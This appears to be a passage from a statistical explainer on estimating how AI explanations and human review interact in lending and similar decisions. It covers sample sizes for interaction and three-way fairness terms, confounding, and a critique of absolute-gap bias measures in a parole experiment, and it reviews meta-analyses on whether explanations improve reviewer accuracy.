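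Researchers can still use a logistic regression to estimate the interaction in percentage points, but the coefficient on the interaction term doesn't measure it. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the coefficient and the interaction can have opposite signs, and that standard software doesn't test the interaction itself for significance. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, report that of 72 articles in economics journals that used interaction terms in such models, none interpreted the coefficient correctly. For two yes-or-no variables, they calculate the interaction by predicting the probability of success in all four cells and taking the difference of differences.

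Once a regression includes other facts about each applicant, the interaction in percentage points differs from person to person. For an applicant with a 5% chance of success under neither safeguard, the log-odds coefficients above give a chance of 10.9% with an explanation, 17.4% with review and 41.2% with both, an interaction of about +18 points. For an applicant who starts at 50%, the same coefficients give an interaction of −7 points. The average of the two is about +5, which describes neither applicant. According to Simonsohn, the economist William Greene objected to reporting averages for this reason and suggested plotting the interaction across the whole range instead.

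Some interactions keep their sign on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox describe a form of hormone replacement therapy that came with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. No change of scale can remove a reversal like that. The scale also can't change the sign when explanations have no effect without review, because the interaction then compares only two success rates, and the higher rate also has the higher log-odds. The choice of scale matters most when each safeguard has an effect on its own. VanderWeele and Knol point out that there must then be an interaction on at least one scale, so readers learn very little from a paper that reports "an interaction" without naming the scale.

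### How many people a study needs

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people. Suppose they divide *N* people equally among the four cells, and outcomes within each cell have standard deviation σ. Each cell average then has variance σ²/(*N*/4) = 4σ²/*N*. The interaction adds and subtracts four independent averages, so their variances add up to 16σ²/*N*. Its standard error is the square root of that, 4σ/√*N*.

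The estimated average effect of explanations is the difference in mean outcomes between the half of the sample that had them and the half that didn't. Its variance is σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*, so its standard error is 2σ/√*N*, half that of the interaction. The coefficient b₁ uses only two of the four cells, so its standard error is 2.8σ/√*N*, which is closer to the interaction's.

Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the sample for the same precision relative to its size, and an interaction half as large needs 16 times. Gelman treats half the average effect as a reasonable default for psychology and medicine but says that this is an assumption. Under that assumption, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When such a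 study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

Ronald Fisher, who pioneered factorial experiments, wrote that they measure interactions as precisely as single effects. His claim relies on Yates's definition of the interaction as half the difference of differences, which also halves the standard error. This doesn't make the interaction easier to detect, because the interaction and its standard error shrink by the same factor.

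For the lender's 400 applicants, 100 in each cell, the standard error is about 8.3 percentage points for the interaction and about 4.1 for the average effect of explanations. The study would detect an average effect of 16.5 points almost every time, but an interaction of −7 points only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting effects of these sizes, the study would need about 200 applicants for the average effect and about 4,400 for the interaction.

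Large interactions take smaller samples to detect. If explanations add 10 points with review and nothing without it, their average effect is 5 points and the interaction is 10, so detecting either takes the same sample size. Researchers who are sure that explanations have no effect without review can put everyone into the two cells with review. The standard error of the interaction is then 2σ/√*N*, and they need a quarter as many people as in the four-cell experiment.

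### When organisations choose their own safeguards

Outside experiments, organisations choose whether to explain and review decisions, and those that do both probably differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose good management raises a lender's share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points, and that 20% of lenders with neither safeguard are well managed, 30% of those with only one, and 80% of those with both. Management then adds 2, 3, 3 and 8 points to the four groups' average accuracy. Leaving management out of the regression adds 8 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 4 points to b₃, so explanations and review look like complements even if neither changes the other's effect.

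The bias depends on how well-managed lenders are distributed across the cells. If 20%, 50%, 50% and 80% of lenders in the four cells were well managed, management would contribute 2, 5, 5 and 8 points. The regression would overstate b₁ and b₂ by 3 points each but estimate b₃ correctly.

Economists faced this problem when testing whether business practices are complements. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, consider firms that choose their practices partly because of benefits a researcher can't observe. For example, one bank may have unusually skilled underwriters and another unusually well-informed customers. Athey and Stern show that the direction of the bias depends on whether the practices really are complements and on whether firms that benefit unusually from one also benefit unusually from the other.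 Several common methods can be biased in similar ways, so agreement among them is only weak evidence that their estimates are right.

Joint adoption is also weak evidence that the two practices are complements. Firms may adopt both because the practices work better in combination, or because a regulator recommends both. Joint adoption also leaves few firms with only one practice, which makes the contribution of any single practice hard to estimate, as Klein (2007) notes in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*. If 450 of 1,000 lenders have both safeguards, 450 have neither, 50 have only explanations and 50 have only human review, the standard error of b₃ is about 1.7 times what it would be with 250 lenders in each group.

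Athey and Stern's remedy is to model the outcome and the adoption of each practice together, using a separate instrument for each practice. An instrument affects whether a firm adopts a practice but has no other connection to the firm's results. Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, used regional differences in Canadian income tax as an instrument for performance pay. For the two safeguards, a researcher might use a regional rule requiring explanations as the instrument for explanations, and a local shortage of qualified reviewers as the instrument for human review. Good instruments are scarce, and the shortage could easily be invalid if it also means that the lender has worse staff in general.

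Researchers who have an instrument or random assignment for only one of the safeguards can answer only a narrower question. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a randomised housing programme for homeless adults. If the programme reduced hospital stays more among those with jobs, the organisers could sensibly target people with jobs. But they couldn't conclude that finding jobs for the others would make the programme work better, because employment might just be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, researchers who randomise explanations among lenders that already have or lack reviewers learn where explanations help most, but not whether hiring reviewers would make explanations more useful.

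The practical importance of these problems is hard to judge in general, but the research on computers is discouraging. Many case studies reported that computers and organisational redesign were complements, but *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, which used workplace survey data, concluded that representative evidence for their supposed role in productivity growth was hard to find.

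### When the data are ratings

Surveys often ask the same person how well the bank explained its decision, how thorough the human review was and how fair the outcome seemed. A customer who likes the bank may rate all three highly, which inflates b₁ and b₂. Her attitude need not create an interaction if it simply raises every answer, but it can create one when answers reach the top of the scale.

Suppose that on a scale without limits, people would rate fairness at 4 with neither safeguard, 5.5 with explanations, 6 with review and 7.5 with both. The interaction is zero. If the questionnaire stops at 7, everyone who gets both safeguards answers 7, and the interaction becomes 7 − 6 − 5.5 + 4 = −0.5. A researcher would report that the safeguards are substitutes only because the scale was too short. Wider scales and questions that draw fewer top ratings help, as does checking how many people gave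 the top answer before trusting a negative b₃.

Measurement error usually pulls b₃ towards zero. Another commenter on Gelman's post, who has published on the subject, argues that even the factor of 16 is optimistic, because the product of two imperfect measures is less reliable than either one. The estimate of b₃ also shrinks in experiments when people don't get what the researchers assigned. Suppose 80% of those assigned an explanation read it and, independently, 80% of those assigned a review get a real one. Then only 64% of the people assigned both safeguards get both. The estimates of b₁ and b₂ shrink to 80% of their true size and the estimate of b₃ to 64%, so the study needs about 2.4 times as many people to detect the interaction.

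The interaction is also harder to detect if nearly all the customers surveyed had a thorough review, because *H* and the product then barely vary. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* notes that selecting people on one variable in this way lowers the chance of detecting an interaction.

### Many decisions by the same reviewer

Experiments on human review usually collect many decisions from each reviewer, and those decisions aren't independent. Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 50 cases, half of the reviewers always see explanations, and two decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or 169, independent ones. An ordinary regression treats all 1,000 as independent, so its standard error is much too small.

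Researchers deal with this by using a mixed model, which adds terms for the ways in which reviewers and cases differ from the average. For reviewed decisions it might be

*Y* = *a* + *u* + (*d* + *v*)*X* + *w* + error.

Here *a* is the average result without explanations, and *d* is the average effect of explanations on reviewed decisions, which equals b₁ + b₃. The term *u* is how much better or worse than average the reviewer is, *v* is how much more or less she gains from explanations than other reviewers, and *w* is how easy the case is. Unreviewed decisions have no *u* or *v* because they have no reviewer.

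A better design gives every reviewer explanations on a random half of her cases. Her general ability then cancels out of the comparison, but differences in *v* between reviewers don't. If the effect of explanations has a standard deviation of 10 points across reviewers, then with 20 reviewers the standard error of *d* can't fall below 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, however many cases each one handles. Reducing it further requires more reviewers. With only a handful, the estimate of this variation is very unreliable. Berrington de González and Cox, discussing the same problem in trials across several medical centres, suggest simply listing the results for each centre.

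If the same reviewer sees some cases with explanations and others without, she may learn from the explained cases what to look for in the rest, which would make explanations seem less useful than they are. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises the general concern that an experiment's design can bias the people whose decisions it measures. One alternative is to randomise one safeguard by office and the other by case. Statisticians call this a split-plot experiment, and *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) sets out regressions suited to it.

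### When b₃ is not significant

A non-significant b₃ means that the data are compatible with no interaction, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. With 400 applicants, an estimate of −7 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −23 to +9. That range includes strong substitutes, no interaction and fairly strong complements, so the estimate doesn't show that explanations and review work independently.

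Instead of testing b₃, researchers sometimes test the effect of explanations separately with and without review and compare the results, which can mislead them. With 50 applicants per cell and the success rates from the example, explanations have a significant effect without review (*p* = 0.04) and a non-significant one with it (*p* = 0.053). But the interaction is −7 points with a standard error of nearly 12, so researchers can't conclude from these results that explanations work only without human review.

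Dropping *XH* from the regression because it isn't significant can also bias the estimated effect of explanations. Many medical trials assume there is no interaction so that they can answer two questions with one sample. The ISIS-2 trial, which Walwyn and colleagues describe, tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on this assumption in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. If the lender's researchers left out *XH*, they would report that explanations add 16.5 points. That estimate would be too low for a lender without reviewers and too high for one with them, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

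To argue that b₃ is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest interaction that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. In the usual version, the test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits. With 400 applicants, the interval extends about 14 points either side of the estimate, so the test can't pass. With 4,400, it extends about 4 points, and the lender could treat the safeguards as independent if the estimate were within about 0.9 points of zero. The limits should be based on how large an interaction would change what the lender does, since any study can pass if they are set wide enough.

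A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose one hypothesis is that b₃ is exactly zero, and the other is that it comes from a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. An estimate of −7 from 400 applicants gives a Bayes factor of about 1.3 in favour of zero, which is almost no evidence either way. The same estimate from 4,400 applicants favours an interaction by about 10 to 1. Unlike a *p*-value, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence for no interaction from a lack of evidence. It also depends on how large an interaction the second hypothesis allows. With a standard deviation of 50 points instead of 10, the estimate from 400 applicants would favour zero by about 4 to 1, because the second hypothesis would put most of its probability on interactions much larger than the estimate. An effect of 50 points is hardly plausible when review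 alone adds 30, so the narrower distribution is the better choice here.

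## How is an effect on group fairness estimated?

A group gap is the difference between two averages, so a regression can estimate it as a coefficient. Suppose *G* equals 1 for applicants in group B and 0 for those in group A, and *Y* equals 1 if the lender wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. In the equation *Y* = b₀ + c₀*G* + error, b₀ is the error rate in group A and c₀ is how much higher the rate is in group B.

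To learn whether a safeguard changes the gap, researchers multiply *G* by the variable for that safeguard. To learn whether explanations and human review affect the gap differently in combination, they need the product of all three variables, called a three-way term:

*Y* = b₀ + b₁*X* + b₂*H* + b₃*XH* + c₀*G* + c₁*GX* + c₂*GH* + c₃*GXH* + error.

For group A, *G* is 0 and only the familiar two-way equation remains. The four terms with *G* describe how group B differs. The invented lender with 2,000 qualified applicants in each group gives these values, in percentage points:

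| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Error rate in group A with neither safeguard | 8.0 |
| b₁ | Effect of explanations in group A without review | 0 |
| b₂ | Effect of review in group A without explanations | −2.0 |
| b₃ | Interaction of the two safeguards in group A | −1.2 |
| c₀ | Gap (B minus A) with neither safeguard | 6.0 |
| c₁ | Change in the gap from explanations without review | 0 |
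| c₂ | Change in the gap from review without explanations | −1.5 |
| c₃ | Change in the gap from explanations with review, minus the change without it | +1.2 |

The last value comes from the four gaps: (5.7 − 4.5) − (6.0 − 6.0) = 1.2. It also equals the interaction in group B (zero) minus the interaction in group A (−1.2). Because *Y* counts errors, a positive c₃ means that the safeguards are substitutes in narrowing the gap. This reading assumes that group B stays worse off. If a safeguard moved the gap from +2 to −3 points, the coefficient would be −5, but the gap would be larger in absolute size and would favour group B.

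When researchers assign the safeguards at random, they can interpret c₁, c₂ and c₃ as effects of the safeguards on the gap. They can't tell from this why the groups respond differently, because group membership isn't randomly assigned.

### Choosing the right people to compare

The fairness measure determines which cases belong in the regression. Selection rates require every applicant, while wrongful rejections require only those who would have repaid. An effect on precision is harder to estimate because precision covers only approved applicants, and reviewers change who is approved. A safeguard can therefore alter the precision gap between groups just by changing who is approved.

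Estimating error rates requires outcomes that lenders seldom see, but randomly assigning cases to reviewers can help. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied New York judges who decide whether defendants go free before trial. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have missed court or been arrested again. But the city assigns judges almost at random, so if one judge released everyone, the rate of such misconduct among her defendants would show the true risk in each racial group. No judge does, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, and extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%.

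White defendants were released 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants appearing in the same courts at the same times. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points on the most cautious estimate and 5.4 points on two others. Adding criminal history and type of charge to the regression reduced the 4.2-point gap by another 0.7 points. The smaller figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because judges may discriminate through those characteristics. Controlling for postcode or length of residence raises the same problem when measuring a gap in a lender's decisions.

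### How many decisions it takes

Suppose researchers divide *N* independent decisions equally among the eight combinations of group, explanation and review. Each cell average then has variance 8σ²/*N*, where σ² is the variance of one decision. The researchers estimate c₃ by adding and subtracting the eight averages. Its standard error is therefore √(64σ²/*N*), or 8σ/√*N*, which is twice that of the two-way interaction.

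*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* explains that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. For yes-or-no decisions that go each way about half the time, the standard deviation σ is 0.5, and the standard error here is 4/√*N*. Detecting a 5-percentage-point effect therefore requires 0.05 = 2.8 × 4/√*N*, which gives *N* = 50,176.

| What researchers want to detect | Standard error | Decisions needed for 5 points |
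|---|---|---|
| An average group gap | 2σ/√*N* | 3,136 |
| An average effect of explanations on the gap | 4σ/√*N* | 12,544 |
| A difference in that effect with and without review | 8σ/√*N* | 50,176 |

A five-point effect is optimistic. If explanations closed the entire 4.2-point gap in New York bail decisions when a person reviewed them, and had no effect without review, detecting the effect would take about 71,000 decisions under the same assumptions. The invented lender's errors are rarer, which lowers σ, but its three-way effect is only 1.2 points. Detecting that effect would take about 295,000 qualified applicants, but the lender has only 4,000.

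Groups of unequal size increase the required sample further. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, notes that the smallest cell largely determines the variance of an interaction. If group B makes up only a tenth of the sample, the requirement rises from 50,000 decisions to about 139,000. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by sampling more cases from the smaller group.

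If explanations can't affect decisions without a reviewer, researchers again need only the cells with review, and 12,544 decisions are enough.

The formula gives a standard error close to the one reported in a recent experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system. Some participants saw explanations, and some saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. The third factor was whether those two assessments agreed, which is a property of the case, as group membership is. With 3,840 decisions at 64% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of 6.2 points for the three-way term. The reported standard error was 0.293 in log-odds, which is between 6 and 7 points at that accuracy. A study of this size can reliably detect only three-way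 effects of about 18 points or more, so its non-significant result does little to rule out smaller ones.

### When reviewers have different gaps

The figure of 50,000 assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar. In New York's immigration court, for example, *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) finds that three judges granted asylum at least 22% less often than the court as a whole, and four at least 22% more often.

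A strict reviewer who handles cases from both groups lowers both approval rates, so her strictness mostly cancels out when researchers subtract one rate from the other to estimate the gap. But differences in how reviewers treat the two groups don't cancel out. In *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012) found large differences of this kind among 70 judges in Cook County, Illinois, where a computer assigned felony cases at random. The racial gap in imprisonment rates was 18 points larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. Among the New York bail judges, Arnold and colleagues estimated that the gap had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

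Suppose an experiment has *R* reviewers with gaps that vary this much, and half of them always see explanations. The variation adds 4 × 3.7²/*R* to the variance of c₃, however many cases each reviewer handles. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, the experiment needs:

| Reviewers | Total decisions |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 61,000 |
| 50 | about 76,000 |
| 20 | about 355,000 |
| 17 or fewer | no number is enough |

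A bank with 20 underwriters would do better to give each of them explanations on a random half of her cases, because her usual gap between groups cancels out when the two halves are compared.

Decisions can also be clustered by case. In the used-car experiment, participants hardly differed in overall accuracy, but some cars were much harder to judge than others. People overrode wrong advice about 15 points more often when the photograph and specification assessments disagreed. But the difference rested on only eight cars of each type, and it was not significant in a test that compared cars rather than decisions (*p* = 0.086). An experiment that represents each group with a few invented applicants has the same weakness, however many decisions it collects.

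### Why chance produces a gap

With so few decisions available, researchers sometimes measure each reviewer's gap separately, ignore its direction, and average the results. This absolute gap is appealing because a reviewer who favours men and another who favours women both count as biased, but it is above zero even when nobody is biased.

An unbiased reviewer who judges four men and four women, with a 60% chance of being right about each, gets the same number right in both groups only 28% of the time. She might get three men and two women right, a gap of 25 points, or two men and three women, a gap of −25. Over many such reviewers these gaps average zero, but their absolute values average 26.7 points.

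If an unbiased reviewer has accuracy *p* and makes *m* decisions per group, the expected absolute gap in her accuracy between two groups is roughly 0.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). This gap shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 each time *m* doubles, so a reviewer who judges more people will look fairer on average, even if she decides in the same way.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the same problem in measures of how a model's performance varies across groups. They proved that several common measures, including the average absolute deviation, overstate the true differences, and their simulations found the same for the others they tested. In a real dataset of 48,842 people, the usual method indicated that how often a model correctly identified high earners differed clearly between racial groups and between age groups. After they corrected for sampling noise,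 the data were compatible with no differences.

### The parole experiment

This problem affects one of the few experiments that directly test whether explanations make reviewed decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Peter Daish and three colleagues asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. They took criminal histories from real court records and made copies of each one that varied the person's race and sex, so that the groups reoffended equally often. An unbiased participant should therefore have had no true gap between groups.

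Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness explanation. The explanation was a chart that supposedly showed how biased the system was against an ethnic group and which factors contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were right half the time, and the charts came from random numbers, so neither could help anyone identify who would reoffend. Participants were about 60% accurate in all three conditions.

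For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute gaps between male and female parole candidates and between Black and white candidates. The average gaps fell steadily across the conditions. Seven of ten gap measures differed significantly, and the researchers concluded that fairness explanations significantly reduced sex and ethnic bias compared with people deciding alone.

The paper doesn't compare these gaps with what chance would produce. The third column below makes that comparison, using the 60% accuracy and assuming independent decisions and no bias in any condition.

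| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy gap expected from chance | Reported gap by sex | Reported gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| With AI advice | 16 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| With AI advice and fairness explanation | 32 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Every reported gap is at or below the level expected from chance. The comparison between the last two conditions matters most because it isolates the effect of the explanations. The gap fell by 6.2 points for sex and 5.6 for race, while a fall of 5.5 would be expected from chance alone.

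The assumption of a 60% chance on every decision is too simple, because some candidates are easier to judge than others. This variation makes the gaps that arise by chance smaller, which may be why the reported figures are slightly lower. But the factor of 1.4 doesn't depend on that assumption. Dividing the gaps with AI advice by 1.4 gives about 12 points for both sex and race, close to the 11 points reported with explanations.

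Chance also accounts for a result the researchers found hard to explain. The charts concerned only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women fell by nearly as much as the gap between races. One would expect similar falls if both gaps shrank because participants made more decisions.

Daish and colleagues did consider the unequal numbers. They report that they simulated the design on synthetic data before the study and found the variability it caused to be non-significant. That would be right for average accuracy, which doesn't depend on how many decisions each person makes, but it can't be right for average absolute gaps. With 48 unbiased participants, the average absolute gap is expected to fall by 13 points from the first condition to the last, with a standard error of about 3.5, so an ordinary significance test would detect the fall more than nine times in ten.

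The measure is too insensitive to show whether fairness explanations work. If participants deciding alone had been 10 points more accurate about one group than the other, their expected absolute gap would have risen only from 26.7 to 27.8.

### A precision figure that doesn't fit

The paper also reports that explanations improved precision, the share of people denied parole who reoffended. Average precision was 45% for people deciding alone, 53% with AI advice and 63% with explanations. The 45% figure is impossible for the decisions taken together. Half the candidates reoffended, so 60% accuracy means that participants denied parole to reoffenders 20 percentage points more often than to others, and most denials must have been correct. Precision would be lowest, at 1/1.8 or 56%, if participants denied parole to every reoffender and to 80% of the others. The 53% figure is slightly too low for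 the same reason.

An average of separate precision scores can be lower than the precision of all decisions together. One possible cause is how the researchers handled participants who denied parole to nobody in some group. Their precision for that group is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but software may record it as 0. This happens most often when each person makes few decisions. If participants had denied parole to 55% of reoffenders and 35% of others in every condition, true precision would always have been 61%. Scoring each combination of sex and race separately, with undefined values as 0, would then give averages of about 45%, 58% and 62%. The first and last are close to the reported figures, and the middle one is less close. This explanation is a guess, but the apparent improvement could have arisen without any change in how people decided.

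### Better estimates of the gap

The simplest improvement is to keep the sign of the accuracy gap by always subtracting the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men. Chance errors then cancel on average whether people make 8 decisions or 32, and more decisions make the estimate more precise without pulling it towards zero. In the parole experiment, the difference in signed gaps between the two AI conditions would have had a standard error of at least 4.3 points, so the study could have reliably detected a change of about 12 points.

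Daish and colleagues used absolute gaps because their pilot studies suggested that opposite biases were cancelling out. If Black participants favour Black candidates and white participants favour white ones, the average signed gap may be zero even though everyone is biased. Researchers who expect this can subtract each participant's accuracy for the other group from their accuracy for their own group, which gives both kinds of favouritism the same sign.

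Researchers who can't predict the direction of an effect can estimate how much true gaps vary between people. Lum and colleagues recommend calculating the variance of the observed values and subtracting the part that sampling noise would produce. Abrams and colleagues instead ran 1,000 simulations to see how much judges' gaps would vary by chance, each time replacing every outcome with one drawn at random from cases in the same month with a defendant of the same race. Judges' actual gaps in imprisonment rates varied more than chance would produce. The gap in sentence length was 10 months larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th, but chance could account for that difference.

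An employer or court may also want to know which individuals have large gaps, but the raw figures would mostly pick out people with few cases. Kline, Rose and Walters faced this problem in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) when they compared racial gaps in how often 97 US employers contacted applicants. Their method accounted for the noise in each estimate and sorted the employers into four grades, which limited the chance of ranking a random pair in the wrong order to 5%.

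For the effect of explanations on the gap, the best approach is usually a single model of all the reviewed decisions:

*Y* = *a* + *u* + (*d* + *v*)*X* + (*g* + *s*)*G* + (*k* + *t*)*GX* + *w* + error.

This model adds terms for group to the earlier mixed model, so *a* and *d* now describe group A. The average gap without explanations is *g*, and the average change in the gap when reviewers see explanations is *k*, which equals c₁ + c₃. Each reviewer's deviations from *g* and *k* are *s* and *t*, just as *u* and *v* are her deviations from *a* and *d*. If each reviewer works only with explanations or only without them, nobody can observe how explanations would change her decisions, so *v* and *t* drop out.

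The term *s* must stay in the model, though many analyses include only *u*. In *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) simulated experiments in which 24 people each worked under one of two conditions and handled both types of case. There was no true interaction, but models without a term like *s* found one 17% of the time when each person made four decisions per type of case, and 40% of the time when each made sixteen. Models with the term found one about 6% of the time. When every reviewer works both with and without explanations, the essential term is *t*.

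Finally, researchers should collect equal numbers of decisions in each condition. A signed estimate doesn't strictly need equal numbers, but they make the estimates for each condition equally precise and keep any measure that depends on the number of decisions comparable. Researchers could still get a fairer comparison from the parole data by randomly selecting eight decisions per participant from each condition, balanced by race, sex and reoffending, and recalculating the gaps. Repeating this many times would keep the result from depending on one draw.

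## Do explanations make reviewers more accurate?

When only a reviewer can act on an explanation, the interaction between explanations and human review is the effect of explanations on reviewed decisions. Dozens of experiments measure something close to this effect. Participants judge cases such as loan applications or X-rays with advice from an AI system, and researchers compare the accuracy of people who see an explanation of the advice with that of people who don't.

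### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles (XAI stands for explainable AI). Participants made yes-or-no decisions that had a correct answer, and each worked with only one kind of support. Haag measured effects in standard deviations of accuracy, so if participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is one percentage point.

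| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice and unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the second comparison bears on the interaction. The first compares people who get advice and an explanation with people who get neither, so the 0.52 includes everything people gain from the advice itself. People who decide without advice also aren't reviewing an automated decision, so they fit none of the four arrangements in the economists' inequality. In the second comparison, everyone reviews advice and only the explanation differs, which gives *Y*(both) − *Y*(review only). The 0.52 is therefore a poor reason for a bank to add explanations, because it could probably get most of that gain by showing its underwriters the score alone.

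An effect of 0.09 is about one percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points. A single experiment would need about 3,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so it isn't surprising that individual studies disagree.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as missing information about how researchers assigned participants to groups, or participants whom they dropped afterwards. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The ratings were also fairly lenient, since Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only flaw was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance.

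The results of the 68 comparisons varied more than chance would explain. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, most of the extra variation disappeared and the average was still 0.10. Explanations therefore seem to have made little difference in most of these experiments.

Earlier analyses reached similar conclusions with fewer studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles and found no added effect from explanations over advice alone. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an early version of the 2026 analysis, covered 16 studies and also estimated the effect at 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The three analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent analyses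 would be.

The kind of explanation doesn't clearly matter either. Haag's 2026 estimates were 0.11 for factor weights, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. However, in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan requests and found that counterfactuals made them more accurate while factor weights didn't. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand.

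### Checking the advice

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that most explanations achieve so little because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. The reviewer has to be able to check the explanation against something she already knows or can look up, with less effort than she would need to work out the answer herself.

An explanation that points to a stranger's unpaid debt on the applicant's file meets both conditions, because the underwriter only has to check one record. "Length of residence −20" doesn't, because the underwriter can confirm that the applicant moved recently and still not know whether she will repay. Many factor weights are like this, so if Fok and Weld are right, we should expect a small average effect.

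The effort required to check the AI's work also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI system summarised a passage and explained its summary. Participants could check its work by reading the passage or by studying the summary and explanation. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos points out that both were equally hard, so it was no surprise that people accepted the system's answer.

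Reviewers may also avoid reading explanations. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI system's risk predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. Chan found that people avoid examining the system's reasoning when doing so might cause them moral discomfort. If reviewers do the same, they could miss the explanations that matter most, such as one showing that the system relies on a proxy feature.

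### Persuasion without checking

An explanation can also make people agree with the system more often without helping them check its recommendations. This may raise their accuracy even though they catch fewer of the system's mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example corrected 5 of 20 wrong recommendations and overrode 8 of 80 correct ones, which left 23 errors. Suppose that explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong. She then corrects only 3 of the wrong recommendations but overrides none of the correct ones, which leaves 17 errors.

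The gain depends on the system being right most of the time. If it were right in only half the cases, the same persuasion would leave her total unchanged, and below half she would make more errors. We therefore can't tell from an average effect on accuracy whether explanations improved checking or persuaded people to follow the advice. Researchers have to report separately what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* and found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance in both cases.

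### The car-price experiment

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied whether explanations might also do harm by making reviewers feel less responsible for the decision. In March 2025 they asked 200 people online whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. All received advice from an AI system, and 102 also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the advice. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the data it received so that it was right only half the time. Participants never learned how well they had done.

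The advice led the average participant to switch from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. It therefore lowered the average score by about 0.4 correct answers out of twelve, or 3 percentage points.

After the last car, participants rated how clear the system's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to harmful switches, from right to wrong:

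| Path from perceived clarity to harmful switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the system's competence | +0.21 |
| Through giving the system more responsibility | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Among people who trusted the system equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it clearer also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both went with more harmful switches. Together, these two indirect paths outweighed the direct one. None of the paths to helpful switches was statistically significant.

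This is a plausible account of why explanations have such mixed results, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not the trust or the sense of responsibility. Participants also gave their ratings after they had finished, so following the system's advice could have affected the ratings, rather than the reverse. Someone who had followed the advice might well decide afterwards that the system was competent, or that any mistakes were its fault.

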